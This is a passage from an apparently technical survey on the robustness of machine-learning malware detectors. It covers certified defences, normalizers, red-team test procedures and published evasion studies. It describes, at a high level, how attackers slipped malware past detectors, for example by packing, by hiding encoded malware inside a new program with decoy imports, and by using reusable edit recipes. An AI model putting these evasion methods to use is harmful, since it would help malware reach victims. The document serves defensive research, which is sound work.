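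There is little evidence on how much detection falls at a fixed false-positive rate. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, cite a drop of about 13% in detection rate from a 2018 study by Incer and colleagues, who considered it a trade-off for security. Results from Abusnaina and colleagues suggest that the drop can be larger. Their model's detection rate fell by about 21 points at a 1% false-positive rate when they removed the EMBER features whose values can be lowered by adding content. Injected sections lowered detection further, perhaps because an increase in a feature could still make the model more likely to classify a file as harmless.

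MalConv already meets part of the requirement, since added bytes can't lower a filter's strongest response if the original windows stay aligned. Fleshman and colleagues (2018) built a monotonic version with only non-negative weights in the last layer. In *DRSM*, Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured its accuracy at 88.36%, compared with 98.61% for ordinary MalConv. The monotonic guarantee also fails if the network compares separate "malicious" and "harmless" outputs, because added content can raise the harmless output more. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) reports that a version supplied for an evasion contest had this fault.

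Herzog and colleagues try to reduce the loss with MalSets, a detector for Android apps. A neural network converts each feature, such as a permission or a function name, into a list of numbers without a monotonic constraint. MalSets keeps the largest value in each position across all features, and only the final step from these values to a score has to be monotonic. None of the five attack families in their benchmark evaded it, and they report that it performs as well as the best existing detectors. The approach could work for a Windows program's imports, which also form a set, but Herzog and colleagues haven't tested it there. They also leave out attacks that remove or disguise features.

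### Votes from separate pieces of the file

Gibert and colleagues train a network to classify a file from a single chunk of z consecutive bytes. To classify a whole file, they split it into non-overlapping chunks, run the network on each one, and label the file malware if at least half of the chunks are classified as malware. Added content can affect the result only through the chunks that contain any of it.

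Suppose an attacker overwrites p consecutive bytes. These bytes can touch at most

Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1

chunks, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The extra one is there because the bytes may start and end in the middle of a chunk. Each affected chunk can switch from malicious to harmless, which lowers the lead of the malicious votes by 2. If n_m chunks are malicious and n_b harmless, the verdict is safe when

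n_m ≥ n_b + 2Δ

Appended bytes don't change existing votes but only add new ones, each of which lowers the lead by 1, so Gibert and colleagues require only n_m ≥ n_b + Δ.

A 200 KB program has 400 chunks of 512 bytes. If 300 are classified as malicious and 100 as harmless, the malicious chunks lead by 200. With that lead, the program is still classified as malicious if an attacker overwrites any single stretch of up to 50,688 bytes, about a quarter of the file, or appends up to 101,888 bytes.

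The condition for additions is slightly too lenient. Appended bytes can change the vote of a partly filled last chunk, and a new section needs an entry in the headers, which changes at least one existing chunk. Each changed vote lowers the lead by 2, while an added vote lowers it by only 1. A careful operator would therefore require a lead a few votes larger than the formula gives. This matters little for a file with 400 chunks but a lot for one with five.

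Content inserted in the middle of a file is harder to handle than appended content because it shifts everything after it. If an attacker inserts 100 bytes near the start, every later chunk begins 100 bytes earlier in the program's original content. Each of these chunks now contains different bytes, so any of their votes might change. The number of affected chunks no longer depends on the size of the insertion.

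Gibert and colleagues solve this by padding the headers and each section with zeros to a multiple of the chunk size. A section of 3,270 bytes becomes 3,584 bytes, which is seven 512-byte chunks. If the attacker then adds a section in front of it, the seven chunks move as a block and keep their contents and votes. A normalizer that rebuilds the layout with 512-byte alignment already adds this padding for 512-byte chunks. The padding doesn't help if the attacker inserts bytes between a section's instructions, because the rest of that section still shifts.

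Many scattered edits also use up the lead quickly. A two-byte change can straddle a boundary and affect two chunks, so 50 separate changes of this kind can affect 100 chunks. In the example, that exhausts the lead with 100 bytes, while a single contiguous edit would need more than 50,000. The guarantee therefore suits injected sections much better than the rewritten and moved instructions that Lucas and colleagues used.

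The researchers tested the method on Windows programs of up to 1 MB from 2019 and 2020. The table shows MalConv's certified accuracy with 512-byte chunks for edits of different sizes relative to the original file.

| Edit | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten bytes | 93.49% | 88.21% | 80.46% | 62.49% | 0% | – | – |
| Added bytes | 94.94% | 93.68% | 91.57% | 88.49% | 85.57% | 43.06% | 0% |

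The guarantee no longer holds once the added content is as large as the program, because harmless votes can then match the malicious ones even if every original chunk is malicious. For a 200 KB program, an attacker needs only another 200 KB, which is easy to add. Larger chunks weaken the defense for small files. A program of 10,000 bytes has only three chunks of 4,096 bytes, and the attacker needs harmless votes from two of them.

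In actual attacks on 500 malicious files, sections copied from harmless programs reduced plain MalConv's detection rate to 26.2%, while the version with chunk voting detected 96.2%, with a guarantee for 93.4%. When the researchers combined five kinds of edit, plain MalConv detected 33.0% and the voting version 85.2%, with a guarantee for 81.6%. The benefit depends on the underlying network. A later variant of MalConv detected 81.0% under the combined attack without any defence and 83.0% with voting.

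On unmodified files, voting lowered MalConv's accuracy only from 96.96% to 96.06%. But these figures come from a simple majority, not from a fixed false-positive rate. An operator who gets too many false alarms would have to demand a larger share t of malicious chunks. With N original chunks, the file then stays flagged after the attacker adds k harmless chunks if

k ≤ n_m / t − N

If 300 of 400 chunks are malicious, a majority rule (t = 0.5) tolerates 200 added chunks, or 100 KB. A stricter threshold of 0.7 tolerates only 28, or 14 KB. The guarantee at a 1% false-positive rate could therefore be much smaller than it appears from the table.

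Voting also fails when somebody hides a small piece of malicious code in a large legitimate program. Most chunks are harmless, so they outvote the malicious ones, and the file evades detection without any edit aimed at the detector. Raff and colleagues avoided this weakness by designing MalConv to keep only the strongest response.

Saha and colleagues' DRSM also cuts files into windows and counts votes. It was 98.18% accurate on unmodified files, and its certified accuracy was as high as 53.97%, depending on what the attacker can do. The proof covers changes to one continuous stretch of bytes. In tests of nine attacks, including some that change bytes in many places, DRSM was more robust than MalConv.

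### Averaging verdicts over shortened copies

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that makes many copies of a file and deletes each byte of each copy with probability q. A network classifies the shortened copies, and the file counts as malware if the network flags enough of them. With q = 99.5%, a 200 KB file shrinks to about 1 KB on average.

Suppose the network flags a share μ of the copies of the original file, and an attacker inserts r bytes. A copy loses all the inserted bytes with probability q^r, and what remains then looks exactly like a copy of the original. At least a share μ · q^r of the new copies must therefore be flagged, whatever the attacker inserted and wherever they put it. With a majority rule, the verdict is safe if

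μ · q^r ≥ 1/2

With q = 99.5% and μ = 95%, this covers up to 128 inserted bytes. For any mixture of inserted, deleted and overwritten bytes, Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee under a somewhat stricter condition, μ − 1 + q^r ≥ 1/2, which covers up to 119 bytes. The edits can lie anywhere in the file, so the guarantee covers 50 scattered two-byte changes.

Even if the network flags every copy, q = 99.5% covers at most 138 edited bytes. Covering a 50 KB section would require a q so close to 1 that a 200 KB program would keep only about three of its own bytes on average, too few for any network to classify it.

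Huang and colleagues confirmed the trade-off on two collections of Windows files. On the collection from public sources, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5% at q = 99.5%, and the guarantee covered 137 bytes for the median file, about 0.06% of the median file's size. At q = 99.9%, it covered 688 bytes, but accuracy fell to 83.7%. On a collection from VirusTotal, accuracy had already fallen to 86.9% at q = 99%, with a guarantee for 68 bytes. These are accuracies, not detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate.

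The operator can choose the share of flagged copies that triggers an alarm. Huang and colleagues used this threshold to raise the median guarantee for malicious files to 582 bytes at the same accuracy. This weakened the guarantees for harmless files, but nobody has much reason to disguise those. The computation is probabilistic because the detector can only estimate μ from a sample of copies. Certifying a file takes on the order of a thousand classifications.

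RS-Del withstood four of six published attacks better than an undefended network, although most of these attacks changed far more bytes than its guarantee covers. The success rate of Lucas and colleagues' displacement attack fell by 20 percentage points.

Gibert and colleagues found RS-Del much weaker than chunk voting, but their version deleted only 3% of the bytes, a setting they attribute to the original paper. In that paper, Huang and colleagues deleted between 90% and 99.9%. The 3% doesn't seem to be a misprint, because classifying 20 copies took about 20 times as long as classifying the whole file once. At 3%, the proof doesn't cover even one edited byte, so the comparison probably understates what random deletion can do.

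### A guarantee for features instead of files

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, apply random changes to EMBER's 2,381 features instead of the file's bytes. They divide the features into groups of about 50, set a fifth of the groups to zero and add random noise to some of the remaining features. Decision trees classify 50 altered versions of each file's features and vote. From the votes, the researchers compute a cautious estimate p of the probability that a version gets the majority verdict, and then a radius

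R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In their example, 90 of 100 versions are flagged, p is about 0.78, σ is 0.3, and R is about 0.23. The verdict is supposed to hold for any feature list within a distance of 0.23 from the original.

This distance doesn't translate into a useful number of edits. EMBER's features include the file size in bytes, and the paper describes no rescaling, so appending one byte moves the list by at least 1, which puts it outside the guaranteed region. The formula also comes from a method that adds noise to every input number, while Giri and colleagues add it to only a tenth of the features in the remaining groups, so it is doubtful that the proof carries over.

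The experiments don't fill this gap. After the researchers rewrote the instructions of malicious files with an automatic tool, the undefended trees still detected 99.80% of them, compared with 99.77% of the unmodified files. Their detection rate fell to 94.77% only after the researchers also disturbed the features artificially, while the voting version stayed at 99.86%. This shows that the voting version resists random noise in the feature list, but an attacker editing a program can't apply that noise directly.

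### EXE-Bench and the usefulness of guarantees

*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 static detectors trained on the same 2017 files. Three of the researchers had also worked on the chunk-voting study, so they had no obvious reason to present that method unfavourably. They measured performance on unmodified files and on newer files, robustness to attacks, and speed. The robustness score averages detection over edits of increasing size, up to several megabytes, and its maximum is 1.

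The table shows part of the results, with running times calculated from the benchmark's speed scores. BBDnn is a deep network that reads only the first 100 KB of a file.

| Detector | F1 score, unmodified files | Robustness | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER's features, decision trees | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| BBDnn, fixed-size chunks | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
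| BBDnn, random deletion | 0.98 | 0.61 | 3.0 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| MalConv, fixed-size chunks | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| MalConv, random deletion | 0.96 | 0.14 | 1.7 |

Every kind of guarantee in the benchmark made BBDnn and MalConv less robust. Two weaker networks mostly improved, but only from scores of 0.01 and 0.06 to 0.19 at most. The detectors with guarantees even had an easier test. Attacking them directly took too much computation, so the researchers tested them only on files prepared against other detectors. Ponte and colleagues suspect that the injected sections, full of content from harmless programs, swayed too many votes. This fits the counting argument, since the guarantee no longer holds once the added content is as large as the program, and some attacks added megabytes.

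The chunk size may also explain part of the difference from Gibert and colleagues' results. Ponte and colleagues give 32,768 bytes as an example of a fixed chunk size, and at that size a 200 KB program has only seven chunks. Some of BBDnn's robustness may come from its short input, which cuts off most of the injected content.

Ponte and colleagues set the other detectors to a 1% false-positive rate but kept a majority vote for those with guarantees, because changing the threshold might invalidate the proofs. The formulas above show that a guarantee can hold at a different threshold, but its size must be recomputed. The table therefore doesn't compare the detectors at equal false-positive rates, and the drawback that matters most to an operator is still unmeasured.

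Chunk voting is at least fast. Random deletion is much slower because the network has to classify 100 copies of each file. This takes 3 seconds per file, so an operator with a million files a day would need about 35 machines. Computing the actual guarantee would take around 4,000 copies per file.

### Adding stripping, and why packing stays outside the guarantees

Stripping could make all three methods more effective, because removed content can't affect a vote or add features. For example, an attacker can void the guarantee of chunk voting by appending 200 KB to a 200 KB program. If the normalizer removes the overlay first, the attacker has to put the same content in a new section, where a separate check on the number and size of sections may detect it.

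Researchers have tested only some of these combinations:

- Abusnaina and colleagues combined stripping with features that additions can't lower, and with a graph model that represents each section separately.
- Wang and colleagues combined normalization with adversarial training.
- Gibert and colleagues tested the zero-padding of sections together with chunk voting. They propose finding and removing the injected content as future work.
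- Huang and colleagues evaluated random deletion on raw files, and EXE-Bench includes no stripping step.

A combined guarantee would also need a reliable normalizer, because monotonic models are safe only if the original content stays in the file. If an attacker can make the normalizer delete a malicious section, features disappear and the score can fall.

The next table applies the three guarantees to edits of a 200 KB malicious program. It assumes 512-byte chunks with a majority rule and deletion of 99.5% of the bytes, and uses the published formulas without the few extra votes.

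| Edit | Monotonic model | Chunk voting | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 KB in a new section | Covered | Covered with a lead of 101 votes | Not covered |
| 250 KB in a new section | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 50 scattered two-byte changes | Not covered in general | Covered with a lead of 200 votes | Covered if about 90% of copies are flagged |
| Packing the whole program | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

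None of the three guarantees covers packing, because it replaces the original bytes instead of adding to them. A program that imports 120 functions from six libraries might list only six functions after packing with UPX, so a monotonic model's score can fall. The proof for chunk voting covers changes to at most half of the program, but packing counts as overwriting all of it. Packing also changes hundreds of times more bytes than the proof for random deletion allows. EXE-Bench doesn't show how well the detectors would handle packed files in practice, because Ponte and colleagues used only unpacked files in their attacks.

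Unpacking a file before detection restores a guarantee only if the unpacker recovers everything the detector relies on. If the UPX tool returns the original program, the detector gives it the same score as before packing. A memory dump without an import table has fewer features than the original program, so even a monotonic model may miss malware that it would have caught before packing.

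## Testing the normalizer against attackers who know it

The guarantees for monotonic models, chunk voting and random deletion hold only for the edits their proofs cover, and a normalizer cancels only the edits its developers thought of. Defenders therefore have to attack the finished system themselves. They should assume that a real attacker knows how it works, because parts of many commercial detectors run on customers' computers, where anyone can take them apart.

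### Robustness to preprocessing

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, list four things that somebody designing an attack on real files has to specify:

- which edits the attacker can make
- which behaviour has to survive, and the automated tests that check it
- what makes the altered file look genuine to a human analyst
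- which preprocessing the attack has to withstand

They call the last one robustness to preprocessing. If T is the attacker's sequence of edits and Λ is the set of operations that a defender might apply before classification, the altered version of a file z is robust when

A(T(z)) = T(z) for every A in Λ

An attack withstands normalization if the normalizer's operations, which for programs might include removing code that never runs, find nothing to change. Pierazzi and colleagues use this condition to criticize earlier attacks on Android malware detectors. One attack adds entries that the app never uses, such as permissions, which a defender can find and ignore. Another inserts function calls that do nothing, which a defender might detect by running the app.

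This equation is too strict for testing a PE normalizer. The normalizer resets the build time and the DOS stub in nearly every file, so hardly any file equals its own normal form, edited or not. An added section can survive normalization and mislead the detector even though the equation fails. A more useful test is whether

f(N(T(z))) < θ

where f, N and θ again stand for the detector's score, the normalizer and the alarm threshold.

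Pierazzi and colleagues explain why a test on lists of features isn't enough. Code that an attacker copies into a program brings its own imports and strings, and these side effects can help or harm the disguise. They prove that an attack on a real file can succeed only if some permitted change to the feature list succeeds. A successful change to the feature list doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because there may be no working file with that feature list. A defender who finds a weakness in the features still has to test whether it works on real files.

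### A test procedure

The tester needs malware that the detector catches before any edit, split into one set for designing attacks and another for measuring them.

1. List the edits that the normalizer claims to cancel. Apply each one to sample files, normalize both versions and compare them byte by byte. A difference means that the normalizer has a bug or that the edit doesn't belong on the list.
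2. Attack the detector with the listed edits and score every candidate after normalization.
3. Add edits that are not on the list, such as new sections, unused imports, functions that run without effect, and packers that the normalizer can't undo.
4. Search for one fixed sequence of edits on the first set of malware, then apply it unchanged to the second set and to other detectors.
5. Run the edited files in a sandbox and compare their behaviour with that of the originals.
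6. Set the alarm threshold on normalized harmless files and report the detection rate at a stated false-positive rate, along with the number of files that the normalizer couldn't process and the running time per file.

The second step matters because an attacker who scores raw files spends most of the search on changes that the normalizer then removes. In an early example from image recognition, *FAdeML* (2018) showed that noise filters in front of a traffic-sign classifier neutralized most existing attacks, but an attack designed with the filter in place still succeeded. The third step can matter even more. Wang and colleagues' normalized classifier covered 35 edits, and its accuracy fell from 71.2% against those edits to 49.9% when the attacker could use 42.

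The fifth step applies to the edited file, not to its normalized copy. Broken files need their own count because they are neither evasions nor successes for the detector.

The result of the sixth step can depend on how failures are counted. Suppose an attacker edits 1,000 malicious files. After editing, 60 no longer run, the normalizer can't read another 40, and the detector catches 810 of the remaining 900. Leaving out both groups of failures gives a detection rate of 90%. If the operator lets unreadable files through, the detector catches 810 of the 940 files that still run, or 86%. If the operator blocks them, the rate is 850 out of 940, or 90%, but every harmless file that the normalizer can't read then counts as a false alarm.

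### One recipe for many files

Labaca-Castro, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Realizable Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Malware*, carried out the fourth step in detail, though without a normalizer.

The first tests used feature lists. The Windows lists recorded which library functions a program uses, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and the Android lists recorded which of 5,000 features an app has. The attacker knew the model and could only add features. Adding 20 features misled the detector more than 95% of the time, whether the attacker chose 20 for each file or used the same 20 for all. Against a detector that used a simple weighted sum of features, the two attacks worked almost equally well however many features were added. The features that count most towards "harmless" are rare in malware, so both attacks add the same ones.

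Real Android apps were nearly as easy to disguise. The researchers took 1,395 pieces of code from harmless apps, along with whatever each piece needs to work, and inserted them into malware to evade DREBIN, a well-known detector that also uses a weighted sum. They chose the pieces using one set of files and tested them on 4,503 malicious apps that DREBIN had detected. A single piece got 4,413 of them (98%) past the detector, and two pieces got all of them past it. Even with five pieces picked at random, the median evasion rate was above 90%.

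The Windows attack used ten edits, including appending bytes, renaming sections, adding imports and packing with UPX, against decision trees trained on EMBER's features. On 100 files, the researchers tried every edit, kept the one that lowered the average score most, and repeated this to build a sequence. They then applied the best sequences to 992 other files. The most successful sequence had four edits and let 298 files (30%) evade detection. Packing alone accounted for 270 of these. Longer sequences did no better. Adding a section after two other edits stopped 301 files from working, compared with an average of 33 for the other sequences.

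Labaca-Castro and colleagues attribute the gap between the two systems to the available tools. Existing programs can take apart and reassemble the bytecode in Android apps, while Windows programs allow fewer edits and break more easily. The 30% therefore reflects the limits of the tools used, and attackers with better ones may do better.

The normalizer from the earlier sections should cancel eight of the ten Windows edits, all except added imports and added sections. UPX's own tool can reverse the packing, which was responsible for most of the evasion, unless later edits stop the tool from recognizing the file. Most of the 298 evasions would therefore probably disappear. But an attacker who searched again with the normalizer in place would concentrate on imports and sections, and Labaca-Castro and colleagues didn't test that.

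### Training on known recipes

Labaca-Castro and colleagues defended against the reusable edits by adversarial training on them, using a neural network for Android. During the last passes through the training data, they repeatedly searched for the recipe that worked best against the partly trained network and applied it to half of the malware.

Editing real Windows files takes too long for this, so the researchers estimated how often the attack changes each EMBER feature, then randomly altered the training features at the same frequencies. This method ignores connections between features. For example, adding a section changes both the number of sections and the file size.

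After training, they ran a new search against each detector. The table gives the percentage of unaltered malware detected and the percentage of malware that evaded detection after one edit and after up to ten edits. The Android figures are for a 1% false-positive rate, and the Windows figures use a threshold corresponding to 0.1%.

| Detector | Unaltered malware detected | Evaded with one edit | Evaded with up to ten |
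|---|---|---|---|
| Android network, no defence | 90.0 | 78.8 | 99.5 |
| Android network, trained on altered feature lists | 87.7 | 18.4 | 66.6 |
| Android network, trained on real recipes | 87.1 | 1.6 | 19.7 |
| Windows trees, no defence | 93.0 | 2.6 | 20.0 |
| Windows trees, trained on simulated recipes | 85.3 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

Training on real recipes worked much better than training on altered feature lists and reduced ordinary detection by almost the same amount. By the break-even calculation used earlier for stripping, the Android defence catches more malware overall once about 4% of malware uses such recipes. For the Windows defence, the break-even point is about 44%, because that defence loses nearly 8 points of detection on unaltered files and the original attack was weaker. The Windows comparison uses the same numerical threshold for both models, so the retrained model may have a different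 false-positive rate.

Labaca-Castro and colleagues argue that the defence makes attackers work harder, because they must either find new kinds of edit or tailor longer sequences to each file, which more often break the malware. Their results support this for an attacker who keeps using the old edits. The new search used the same 1,395 pieces of Android code and the same ten Windows edits, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to find new ones. On Android this may be easy, because attackers can automatically cut fresh pieces of code out of other harmless apps. The researchers say that they can't guarantee robustness to edits nobody has listed.

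A normalizer has the same gap, but an edit that it cancels exactly stays useless to the attacker. By contrast, 19.7% of the Android malware still evaded the trained network.

### The 2020 evasion contest

Microsoft and the security company CUJO AI ran the 2020 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, a two-round contest in which attackers had to beat defences that other people had built. To qualify, a defence had to flag at most 1% of harmless files, catch at least 90% of malware and answer within five seconds when tested on files that the entrants had never received. Attackers then got 50 malicious programs to disguise. They could submit files to the defences but saw only the verdicts, and a sandbox checked that each disguised program still behaved like the original.

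PEberus, the winning defence described in *Against All Odds*, flagged a file as soon as any one component did. Three components checked the file's layout for non-zero bytes between sections, an overlay that was large relative to the file, and identical sections, which appear when an attacker adds the same harmless content repeatedly. Files that passed went to four decision-tree models, which used EMBER's features without the header group, and to a monotonic model that counted short byte patterns. PEberus also applied signature rules and compared files with those it had already flagged.

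The layout checks cover several of the regions that a normalizer clears, but they raise an alarm instead of deleting anything, so they cannot remove bytes that a program needs. They may raise an alarm on a harmless installer with a large overlay, although PEberus stayed within the contest's 1% limit.

Of the working files that attackers submitted, 23% evaded PEberus, compared with 58% for the second-placed defence and 94% for the organizers' EMBER model. One entrant used an automatic search to place harmless content in the overlay or a new section, and none of these files evaded PEberus. Another signed the malware with home-made certificates, and 18% of those files evaded it. Only one team got all 50 programs past PEberus.

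In *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware*, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2020) describe how their own team did it. They had also entered the second-placed defence, so they knew one of the target models well. The table shows how many of the 50 programs evaded each defence at each stage.

| Attack | EMBER model | Their own model | PEberus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appended strings and random bytes | 36 | 8 | 0 |
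| Malware carried inside a new program | 50 | Not all | Not all |
| The same, with unused imports | 50 | 50 | 21 |
| The same, with the carried malware encoded | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The team's own model relied heavily on the names of imported functions, and the new program imported one that is common in malware of this type. The team first tried to hide it by packing the file, but the model became more certain that the file was malicious. They then gave the program the same imports as a harmless Windows application by adding calls in code that never runs. PEberus seemed to recognize parts of the malware inside the new program, and encoding those parts hid them.

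The attack took 741 queries to get 50 programs past three defences each, or about 15 queries per program. Ceschin and colleagues describe this as fewer than five queries per sample, which is the average over the 150 evasions (4.94).

PEberus made appended content useless, so the team moved the malware into a new program instead. This took skill and some prior knowledge of the defences, but it produced a reusable transformation that disguised malware from 30 families. Stripping would not have stopped it, because the new program needs the data it carries. The defender would have to extract and decode the hidden program, much as with packing. Ceschin and colleagues recommend this, but note that the contest's time limit made it impractical.

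Reuse also made more of the disguised programs resemble one another, because they shared headers, instructions and libraries. Ceschin and colleagues suggest comparing new files with disguised ones that a detector has already caught. PEberus made this kind of comparison, but it needed an earlier file that it had flagged, and the final disguise got every file through.

The team also retrained their model on 594 evasive files from the 2019 contest. It then detected all the disguised malware, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 78.54%. They conclude that the disguised files are too similar to harmless ones. The model's threshold may also have contributed. The model accepted a file only if it gave it more than an 80% chance of being harmless, so a modest shift in these probabilities could have pushed many harmless files below that limit. Detecting all the malware means little when most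 harmless programs are also flagged, so the comparison would have been informative only if the team had reset the threshold after retraining to bring the false-positive rate back to 0.1%.

### A pipeline of three detectors

Operators usually combine several detectors, and an attack that works on one may fail against the rest. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes OBELISK, a pipeline built to study this. Its first stage has 236 signature rules for known malware and a list of known harmless files. The second uses decision trees trained on EMBER's features. In the third, an emulator runs the file and a neural network classifies it from a record of its behavior.

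The researchers disguised 700 malicious programs by appending up to 1.5 KB of data or by adding sections copied from harmless software. One attacker knew nothing about the pipeline and practised on a substitute model. The others knew the signatures, the trees or both. The researchers counted an attacker as successful on a program if any of that attacker's versions of it went undetected.

In the standard pipeline, the signatures stopped about 75% of attacks by attackers who didn't know the rules and about 25% of attacks by those who did. Attackers who knew the rules could keep adding sections as long as they avoided content that matched a rule. Some harmless programs contain such content by chance, but sections from Windows 11 files never did. Knowing the rules therefore made the attack more effective with little extra effort, which is a good reason to assume in a test that the attacker knows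 them.

The standard pipeline emulates every file that the first two stages don't settle, including most harmless ones, and takes at least 4 seconds per file on average. Other versions skip the emulator when the trees are confident, which makes most of them about ten times faster. The version that was quickest to train still detected about 96% of unaltered malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%. But its neural network was trained on only 3,373 emulator reports instead of 67,611, and it stopped almost none of the attacks that got past the first two stages. The standard pipeline was the most robust against nearly every type of attacker.

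Attacks also made the pipeline slower. Added bytes take time to process, and files that mislead the early stages go on to the emulator, which needs about 8 seconds for each. An operator with a million files a day would need about 46 machines at 4 seconds per file, and about 94 if every file went to the emulator. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether attackers could overload a detector this way. Tests of a normalizer's running time should therefore include edited files.

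The study did not include a normalizer. One would have removed the appended bytes, leaving the attacker only the added sections. The study also excludes files that a stage failed to process and doesn't measure the effect of packing. Because the emulator is slow, the researchers developed attacks against the early stages, then tried them on the whole pipeline. They expect an attacker who searched against the complete system to do at least as well.

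### Repeated attack and retraining

Labaca-Castro and colleagues searched for new recipes during training, but a defender can also alternate between attacking the model and retraining it. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest on EMBER's features and attacked it with a program that learns which edits work. The edits included appended content, new sections, header changes and equivalent instructions. They added the evasive files to the training data, retrained the model and attacked again, until the attack produced few or no new evasive files.

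The table shows the percentage of malicious test files that evaded detection for three malware families, which the researchers chose because the attack worked well on them.

| Family | Before retraining | After one round | After repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83 | 6.25 | 0 |
| Strab | 77.36 | 45.28 | 1.89 |
| DCRat | 96.00 | 90.00 | 0 |

One round of retraining was almost useless for DCRat. The attack produced 155 new evasive files in each of the first three rounds and then none. For Strab, it produced 128, 118, 25, 99 and 1 over five rounds. Because the fourth round produced about four times as many files as the third, a tester who stopped after the third would have wrongly thought that the attack was nearly exhausted.

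The average number of queries per successful Strab evasion rose from 31 to 3,118, which the researchers present as a hundredfold increase in the attacker's effort. Judging by the percentages, the test set probably had 53 malicious files. If so, 1.89% is one file, and the average of 3,118 queries comes from a single success. Zero evasions among about 50 files is also compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 6%.

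Attackers limited to these edits clearly had to work harder. Jurečková and colleagues used the same kinds of edit in every round, so they didn't test attackers who switched to other kinds. A normalizer cancels several of these edits, so the model may have used part of its training learning to ignore changes that stripping would have reliably removed.

The experiments were also too small to set a realistic alarm threshold. Each family had 250 malicious and 250 harmless files in total, and if the test sets were balanced, each contained about 50 harmless files. A single false alarm would then mean a 2% false alarm rate, so the study can't show how many detections would remain at a 1% rate.
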